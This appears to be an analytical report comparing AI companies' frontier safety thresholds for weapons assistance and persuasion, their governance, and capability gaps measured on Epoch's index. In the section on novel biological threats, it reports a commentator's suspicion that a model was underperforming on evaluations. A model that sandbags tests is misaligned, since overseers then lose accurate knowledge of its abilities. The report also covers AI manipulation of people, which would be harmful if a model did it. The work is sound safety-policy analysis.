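| Google DeepMind: critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
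| Google DeepMind: tracked level | The same | A material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

Google DeepMind's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and they apply whether or not a weapon is novel. The company added the tracked level in April 2026 to catch risks that appear before the critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that this was the first version of the framework the company published without a press release.

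The same model could be above one company's threshold and below another's. Suppose a model gives a well-funded team the idea for a new pathogen, but the team still needs a leading specialist to turn the idea into a weapon. OpenAI might rate the model Critical if the team's own expert lacked only the idea. The model would not reach CB-2, because the team would still have to recruit the specialist. Google DeepMind's levels might not apply, because the team is well funded.

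The companies also commit to different responses when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI has committed to halting development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic promises to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its current ones, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but says it can't commit to that alone, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research. If a model crosses only CB-2, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

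### Does persuasion belong on the list?

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy and the four kinds of weapon that Google DeepMind now covers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its new criteria.

Under those criteria, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm meets five conditions:

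1. There is a plausible way for AI to cause it.
2. Tests can measure the capability behind it.
3. It is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It is new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
5. It is immediate, or nobody can undo it.

Persuasion fits the second condition well, since researchers have measured it in experiments with tens of thousands of people. It fits the fifth least well, because opinions changed by a conversation mostly change back and opponents have time to reply. But this argument is weaker for elections, where the result stands even after the campaign's effect wears off.

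OpenAI planned instead to address persuasion by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and by watching for violations after release, according to Fortune (2025). These measures fit the problem in one respect, because the damage a persuasive model does depends largely on who uses it and how many people they reach, which OpenAI can't learn from a test before release.

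thezvi found the company's reasoning unpersuasive. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but argues that no such response could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone to act, which was OpenAI's original Critical level. He also thinks a safety framework should track risks long before they become problems. Current models are far below that level, but this supports his case for tracking, since a company that stops measuring an ability might not notice when it approaches the danger point.

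OpenAI could instead have put persuasion on the 2025 framework's second list, of "research categories", which covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five conditions. That list includes nuclear weapons. According to thezvi, he asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the argument and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. The list covers persuasion only in its long-range autonomy category, which includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

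Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite five months later and added a critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning influence that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change a lot.

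The experiments against debaters do not show that any model has reached that level. The models changed people's beliefs substantially, but about matters such as the Parthenon Marbles, and the only behaviour anyone measured was giving away part of £1. They also persuaded people mainly by supplying information, which isn't manipulation unless the information is misleading. Google DeepMind gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so two evaluators could judge the same results differently.

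Google DeepMind and OpenAI agree that society can defend itself against manipulation to some extent. Google DeepMind cites this and the slower pace of the harm as reasons not to require very costly security for models that can manipulate people. OpenAI cited a similar view as a reason to drop the category. Google DeepMind's conclusion seems to follow better. If society can deal with part of a risk, weaker safeguards may be enough, but the company still needs to know how large the risk is.

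Anthropic's policy has no persuasion threshold. Holden Karnofsky proposed one in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), where he calls a capability that should trigger strong safeguards a tripwire. His tripwire for persuasion is a dramatic increase in how much professional persuaders can achieve per dollar, for example in votes changed.

The result depends heavily on which costs an evaluator includes. An elite debater paid £30 an hour costs £7 for a 14-minute conversation and moves opinion by 8.3 points, so each point costs about 84p. If an AI conversation costs 10p and moves opinion by 12.9 points, each point costs less than 1p, about a hundred times cheaper. But if a campaign must also spend £5 to get each person to talk, each point costs about £1.45 with the debater and 40p with the AI, which is then less than four times cheaper. Karnofsky's tripwire covers scale,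 which experiments on single conversations miss, but an evaluator would need figures from real campaigns to apply it.

### What the law counts

OpenAI's documents cover persuasion again because of European regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of the main risks to assess. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, the same four kinds of weapon, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion.

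OpenAI describes levels of severity for all of those risks except harmful manipulation. For weapons, it describes three tiers, and the upper two repeat its definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. For manipulation, it says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Monitoring can reveal things that a test can't, such as hundreds of accounts pushing the same message. But a campaign may already have reached its audience by the time the company detects it, and a company can't monitor people who download an open model and run it themselves. Testing before release wouldn't stop those people either, but it would warn everyone else what the model could do.

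California's law defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but has no equivalent for changing people's opinions. Persuasion could still matter indirectly, because the law covers extortion by an AI acting without human supervision, and extortion works by influencing the victim. But a legal campaign that used AI to swing an election would fall outside the definition, however effective it was.

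The law and the companies also differ on how much harm is catastrophic. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A chemical attack that killed 200 people and seriously injured nobody else would count under OpenAI's governance framework but not under the other two definitions.

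### Acting before proof

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it was treating the model as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI has since said more generally that a model that fails certain tests probably hasn't reached a threshold, but a model that passes them may or may not have. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as though it has. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

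Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2024. Its earlier policy relied on tests specified in advance. The new version required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release the model with fewer safeguards.

The case for acting early can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile on average if

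p × L > C

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million in lost sales and delayed research, and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if the model is dangerous. They are worthwhile if the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A company that waited for definitive evidence would not adopt them until that chance was close to 100%.

The figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, particularly L. But the argument holds even if they are far off. If the loss were a tenth as big, a 10% probability would be enough.

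Precaution also has drawbacks. Biologists doing legitimate research have some of their questions refused, and the rating becomes less informative. ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated High, although OpenAI released them 16 months apart and Astra is far better at practical virology. A company that raises a rating on suspicion also needs to decide what evidence would lower it. Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models from about the same time as ChatGPT agent, found no clear benefit to novices, but it was too small to show that the High rating had been a mistake.

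The same rule is harder to apply to Critical, because a model at that level triggers a halt in development. That makes C, the cost of acting, far higher, but L, the potential loss, rises too. If a halt cost $10 billion and a new pandemic cost $1 trillion, a 1% chance of the pandemic would again be enough to justify acting. OpenAI has begun working on four scenarios to prepare for a model that is Critical in biology. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra probably isn't at that level yet, but he isn't confident. He would worry more if the model weren't already Critical in cybersecurity.

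### Where known ends and novel begins

Anthropic's hardest judgement so far was that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. The company reached this conclusion in the model's system card, published on 9 June 2026, although it said there that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The two statements can both be true because Anthropic sets the CB-2 threshold at replacing a scarce expert, which is a higher bar than providing help. The company imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. This team still lacks knowledge that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. To cross the threshold, a model must supply that knowledge for the whole project, from designing the weapon to using it.

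Suppose the team has a 1% chance of success alone, 5% with the model and 30% with one of those specialists. The model makes the team five times as likely to succeed, which is significant help by any ordinary standard. But it adds only 4 of the 29 percentage points that the specialist would add, so it is a poor replacement.

Someone might object to the threshold because a fivefold increase in the chance of a catastrophe, as in this example, matters even if a human specialist would have increased it more. Anthropic also requires help with the whole project, so its threshold excludes a model that supplies only a dangerous idea, even though an original idea might be all that a capable team lacks.

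Anthropic revised this threshold in May, two weeks before its judgement on Mythos 5. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, describes the new version as more specific about what crossing the threshold means. This is an improvement, since "replaces a specialist" is easier to test than "helps significantly".

The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic changed the definition shortly before applying it to its own product. In March 2025 it had introduced a higher threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons. Mythos 5 looks much closer to that older threshold, which required a model to provide substantial help but not to replace anyone. But the two thresholds describe different teams, so this doesn't prove that the model would have crossed the older one.

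The change probably made little difference to the safeguards on Mythos 5, because Anthropic plans to extend the kind of protection it already uses for CB-1 to cover CB-2. The judgement mattered more for its effect on governments and other developers, who would probably have treated the first crossing of a novel-weapons threshold as a major event.

Even a precise threshold needs a boundary between known and novel weapons. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) writes that one of the five cases of misuse Anthropic disclosed in September involved a researcher studying how the H5N1 influenza virus adapts to mammals. H5N1 is a known threat, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people. A version that did would be new, even though most of it would be familiar.

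OpenAI avoids part of this problem by basing its Critical definition on severity and automation as well as novelty. A new threat must be about as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top category, and full automation can make even a known threat count as Critical. In OpenAI's earlier framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, a single definition covered both an expert's novel threat and a beginner's attempt at any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Separating the two made the ratings more informative but also made the boundary between them much more important.

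### Compared with whom, and with what?

OpenAI compares a model's help at the High level with the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares CB-2 with the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares its levels with a world without generative AI. The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a group's chance of making a known weapon is 10% with a new model, and these are its chances without it:

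| What the group has instead | Chance of success | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 2% | 8 points, or 5 times |
| The best AI of 2023 | 3% | 7 points, or 3.3 times |
| Rival AI models on sale today | 8% | 2 points, or 1.25 times |

One good argument for comparing a model with today's rivals is that the comparison shows what difference releasing this particular model would make, and a company can't change what its competitors have already done.

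When each model is compared only with the one before, danger can accumulate without any company being responsible for much of it. If each of ten successive models raises the chance of success by 10% over the previous one, no single increase will look alarming, but together they will multiply the chance by about 2.6. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point reveals this gradual growth.

All three companies define thresholds against fixed or AI-free baselines but leave room to consider competitors when deciding what to do. Google DeepMind may take into account whether another public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company,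 to approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on comparison with competitors. Without such a check, each company could justify going ahead by pointing to the others.

A baseline fixed at 2021 is hard to test because researchers can't recreate that year's internet for a control group. Participants in a new trial will have read AI-written pages and probably used a chatbot for years. Blocking AI tools during the trial doesn't remove what people have already learned from them.

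Evaluators also need participants who resemble the people each threshold describes. Active Site's novices, mostly undergraduates, roughly matched those in OpenAI's High level and in CB-1. Nobody has published a trial with a team like the one in CB-2, which has money, time and several highly trained members, so companies have the least direct evidence for judging the most dangerous threshold. The closest trial is Anthropic's, in which 33 biologists only wrote plans.

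### Who decides?

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported that OpenAI had dissolved the specialist team behind much of this work and divided its responsibilities for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks among other departments. This could bring safety work closer to the people building the models, but it also leaves no single team responsible for comparing the risks.

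At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on each risk report, a regular assessment of the dangers of the company's models. Anthropic promises a full outside review, by people with no financial interest in the company, only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, so crossing CB-2 alone would not trigger one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time.

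In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi objects that the companies still largely decide what the safeguards are and when a risk is serious enough to act on, and wants people outside the companies to do more.

His model is a decision from 2023, when H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency, so Panjabi checked data from nearby hospitals, found no unusual number of cases and advised waiting. He proposes three similar triggers for AI:

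| What would trigger action | What Panjabi says it requires |
|---|---|
| A non-expert uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Tools that mark and trace the output of biological design systems |
| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines |

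Panjabi's triggers are more useful than a model's test score because they concern what people can do in a laboratory. But the first two actions on his list are ways of detecting the trigger, so they would have to be in place before it happened. In the influenza case, the trigger would have led to a briefing for the president and billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments. Panjabi's list has no equivalent emergency response, such as withdrawing a model from sale.

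To address vague thresholds, Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could practically run. In his example, an AI guides an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. Tests that are easier to run would cover skills that the full task requires, so failing one would be good evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval. If a model passed the limit eval, no harder practical test would be left, and Karnofsky thinks the company should assume that the danger may be real.

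Active Site's trial is the closest anyone has come to a limit eval for known biological threats. Such trials take so long that they are better suited to checking whether cheaper tests work than to deciding on each release. Karnofsky also points out that companies published their early thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them, which made it hard for others to suggest better ones.

Governments have legal powers that outside evaluators lack, and they have access to the classified information needed to test AI models on nuclear weapons. So far, the European code and California's law leave companies to write their own detailed thresholds. Because of the code, OpenAI put manipulation back on a list, but it didn't specify how much manipulation would be too much.

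Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe, and whether the proof is good enough. It suggests national regulation as one way to do this. It also admits that developers may disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like.

The main argument for letting companies set thresholds is that they can update them quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July, much faster than any legislature could. But one of those revisions changed the novel-weapons threshold shortly before the Mythos 5 judgement. An outside body could let companies keep revising their thresholds but require them to judge the next model under both the old and new wording, so everyone could see whether the change had altered the result.

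## How wide is the gap on a common scale?

The gap between out-persuading experts and inventing a novel biological threat is at least 38 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about two and a half years of progress. That assumes GPT-4o was capable enough to beat the experts when OpenAI released it in May 2024. The gap is much smaller for easier stages of weapons work. Models were answering virology questions better than experts about 11 months after GPT-4o's release, with an ECI score about 18 points higher.

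Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates each one's difficulty using models tested on several of them, so a model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so 38 points is almost twice the difference between those two models.

*Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, identifies the method as item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, the theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

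score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1. A model at 129 would score 25% on it, and a model at 167 would score 94%.

Epoch publishes the scores and release dates but has not matched them to persuasion or weapons work, so the choice of model for each milestone is a judgement. All gaps in points or months in this section, including the last two columns of the table, were calculated for this report from the published figures.

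| Milestone | Model | Release | ECI | Points after GPT-4o | Months after GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating ordinary people in debate, with personal information about them | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | −2.6 | −14 |
| Out-persuading experts in text | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Beating experts on virology questions | o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 18.3 | 11 |
| OpenAI's High rating for help to novices | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 21.2 | 15 |
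| OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 38.2 | 28 |
| Conceiving novel biological threats | None; GPT-6.2 Astra fell short | November 2026 | Probably 167 or more | More than 38 | More than 30 |

Most of the scores use data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, so its score comes from a later edition of the index. Epoch AI explains that old scores can shift between editions because it fits all the models together each time it adds data. GPT-4's score was 125.8 in an earlier edition and is 126.2 now, so mixing editions probably adds less than a point of error.

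The virology entry is an upper limit. Leading models had outscored the experts by June 2025, when o3 and the slightly stronger o3-pro had the highest scores on the index. The first model to outscore the experts therefore can't have scored much above 147 on the index, and may have scored less.

thezvi reports that Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Claude Fable 5.2, but gives no score. Epoch's trend line predicts about 168 for a leading model released in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 165 to 174. The 38-point figure doesn't depend on GPT-6.2 Astra's exact score, because OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167, only High in biology.

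The figure for novel threats is a lower bound because no model is known to have reached the upper end. At the current pace, each month without a success adds a little over a point. But the bound holds only if the two pandemic experts saw the best GPT-6.2 Astra could do. If it was underperforming, as thezvi suspects, the true gap could be less than 38 points.

### Turning points into months

One way to convert points into time is to divide by the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier estimate was about 15 points a year. A gap of 38.2 points is equivalent to 33 months of progress at 14 points a year, or 31 months at 15.

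The other way is to count the months between releases, which gives only 28 months from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra. The two results differ partly because the first reasoning models were about three to four points above the old trend line, and a yearly rate leaves out that jump.

Months are a less stable measure of the gap than points because they depend on how fast companies were improving their models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are 2.6 points and 14 months apart, while o3 and GPT-5 are 2.9 points and less than four months apart. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. At that pace, the same 38-point gap would have taken more than six years to close.

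The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval is 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. If the true scores were at opposite ends of those intervals, the gap could be as small as 15 points or as large as 24, though errors that extreme are unlikely to coincide. The index is least precise at the top and bottom of its scale, where fewer benchmarks are neither too easy nor too hard. The interval is about nine points wide for GPT-4 and six for Claude Fable 5, but under three for o1, a model from December 2024.

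### When did AI become good enough to beat experts?

The starting point is the weakest part of the calculation, because the ChatGPT-4o that competed was probably newer than any version Epoch has scored. Hackenburg and colleagues began their contests in October 2025, and the newest version of GPT-4o in Epoch's data dates from November 2024.

This matters because the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The three versions from 2024 all scored about 129 on the index. If the March 2025 version was as capable as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released a month later, it would have scored about 137.5.

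Somebody who doubts that any version of GPT-4o was enough could start from Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest persuaders in the contests. It scores 144.4 and came out in August 2025. The choice of starting point changes the smaller gaps most:

| Starting point | Gap to expert-level virology answers | Gap to the High rating for novices | Gap to novel threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as first released (128.8) | 18.3 points, 11 months | 21.2 points, 15 months | More than 38 points and 30 months |
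| GPT-4o of March 2025, if it matched GPT-4.1 (137.5) | 9.5 points, about 1 month | 12.5 points, about 5 months | More than 29 points, about 20 months or more |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (144.4) | 2.6 points, but 4 months earlier | 5.6 points, 2 days | More than 22 points and 15 months |

In the last row, expert-level virology appears higher on the index but at an earlier date, because o3 was a stronger model than Claude Opus 4.1 and came out first.

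The gap between persuasion and novel threats is at least 22 points whichever starting point is used. But the choice of starting point does affect the claim that AI beat expert persuaders a year before it beat expert virologists. That claim holds only if the original GPT-4o could have won the persuasion contests, which nobody tested.

The starting point could also be too late. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a larger model chose its replies, but it scores only 115.4. If better training could make a model of that size as persuasive without the larger model's help, expert persuasion would require very little general capability, and the gap to novel threats would be more than 51 points.

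### How firm are the other end points?

A safety rating records a company's decision, which may come well before or after the model acquires the ability. Anthropic added its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which scores 143.0, seven points below GPT-5. If the gap that starts at GPT-4o ended at Anthropic's decision instead of OpenAI's, it would shrink to 14 points and 12 months.

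Both decisions were precautionary, so real help in the laboratory may require a higher score than either. The best models scored about 147 in early summer 2025, when Active Site's trial was starting, and the trial did not show that AI helped more novices finish the core tasks. No published trial has tested a stronger model in the same way. If a model needs a score of 160 to make a clear difference to novices, the gap from GPT-4o would be about 31 points instead of 21.

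OpenAI's High rating also covers a wide range of ability, spanning at least 17 points on the index from GPT-5 at the bottom to GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. OpenAI said it was still "treating" models as High in biology when it released the GPT-5.6 family, whose members score from 156.2 to 161.1.

The Critical threshold in cybersecurity is easier to place on the index. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 161.1, did not reach it, but OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167, does. If the index tracks hacking ability reasonably well, the threshold is between those scores, or 32 to 38 points above GPT-4o.

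The ratings also allow a comparison of cybersecurity and biology that doesn't depend on persuasion. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, scores 156.2. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical about seven months later, with a score about 11 points higher. In biology, no model has reached Critical yet, and the gap from the first indexed model at High is already more than 17 points and 15 months. OpenAI may have applied the High rating earlier in biology as a precaution, which could explain part of the difference. The difference also fits the view that AI produces original work sooner in fields where a computer can check the results.

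### Comparing like with like

Researchers have tested persuasion by having the AI compete with experts, but they usually test weapons-related ability by giving the AI to novices. This difference could make a gap appear even if the model were equally good at both.

The contests against debaters included something close to an uplift test, because 43 of the debaters trained with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated their gain at 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. By this measure, the AI added little or nothing to the debaters' persuasiveness, although it had already beaten all of them by itself.

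Biology gives the opposite impression if evaluators judge the model by its own answers. The model was ahead of the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test by June 2025, but the novices in the laboratory trial got no clear benefit in finishing the work. The fairest comparison is therefore between tests in which the AI works alone, in writing, against experts. On those tests the gap is about 18 points and 11 months, or less with a later starting point.

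The gap between the hardest tasks in the two areas can't be measured. No model has been shown to persuade almost anyone to take action, which was OpenAI's original Critical level for persuasion, or to conceive a dangerous new pathogen. Either could require a score of 170 or 200, and the index can't be used to predict which would come first.

Dating each ability by when someone demonstrated it would change the order again. OpenAI first gave a model its High rating in biology in July 2025, three months before the contests with debaters began. Release dates are a better guide because a model has its abilities before anyone tests them, but researchers can use those dates only if they know exactly which version they tested.

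### Does one scale suit both abilities?

The case for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found an average correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark puts the models in the same order. The typical correlation was at least 0.68 whether the two benchmarks covered the same kind of task or different kinds. If persuasion and biology follow the same pattern as the skills in the index, a model's score should be a fair guide to its ability in both.

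But the index contains little that resembles persuasion or weapons design. Epoch sorted the benchmarks in that comparison into maths, coding, reasoning and other. A benchmark can't easily measure whether a stranger changes their mind or a cell culture dies. Even among the benchmarks Epoch uses, the correlation with the overall index ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, so some skills follow it only loosely.

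Persuasion seems to follow the index only loosely, at least among strong models. Claude Opus 4.1 was more persuasive than GPT-5.4, which scores 12 points higher on the index, and Grok 4.20 came last of the six models in the contests despite scoring 152.1. The starting point of the gap may therefore be a minimum score that models passed some time ago, above which the index poorly predicts how persuasive a model is.

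Models with similar index scores can also perform very differently in a single profession. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about level on the index, yet OpenAI reports that Astra's pass rate on a benchmark of legal assignments is more than double Fable's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. Such strict marking can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in results. Mistakes can also ruin a weapons project, so a model could need to be far more reliable than its index score suggests.

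A steady rise in the index can hide sudden changes in a particular skill. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra made a huge jump on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, which he takes as a sign of how quickly AI can go from "not that helpful" to "very helpful" at a task. The index's formula allows for such jumps. To go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, a model must gain about 4.4 / a index points. When a is 0.1, that is 44 points, or about three years at the current pace, but when a is 0.4, it is only 11 points, or about nine months. If skill at conceiving new threats rises as quickly as in the second case, a model could be weak at it one year and good at it the next.

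The software around a model also affects its results. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. An attacker or laboratory that built better software around an existing model might therefore get abilities from it that its place on the index would not predict.

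Developers can also train models specifically for the benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges could make some scores too high. If GPT-6 Astra's score were five points too high, the gap from GPT-4o would still be 33 points, far more than the gap to expert-level virology. Companies' own versions of the index can't show whether Epoch's scores are too high. Anthropic's relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*.

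The strongest objection is that the index covers general-purpose models but not biological design tools. The drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules in 2022 and the models that wrote working viral genomes had far less general capability than GPT-4o. The 38 points therefore show how far general-purpose models have advanced without being known to conceive a novel threat, but not how much general capability an AI needs to contribute to one, especially if an expert supplies the goal.

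### Why the time horizon can't check the upper end

METR's time horizon would be a natural second measure of the gap, but METR considers its estimates above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models' time horizons had reached that length by spring 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need many tasks that it often fails. Few of METR's tasks are long enough for the newest models. If there were only ten such tasks and a model had an 80% chance of completing each, it would complete all ten about 11% of the time, leaving evaluators no failures from which to estimate its limit. One task with a faulty scoring program could also change the estimate by many hours.

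The time horizon can therefore help place GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, but not the models at the upper end of the gap. METR could fix this by adding tasks that take people weeks, although it would have to pay skilled people to complete them first. Since most of METR's tasks involve software, a set with longer tasks would be a better check on the cybersecurity milestone than on persuasion or biology.
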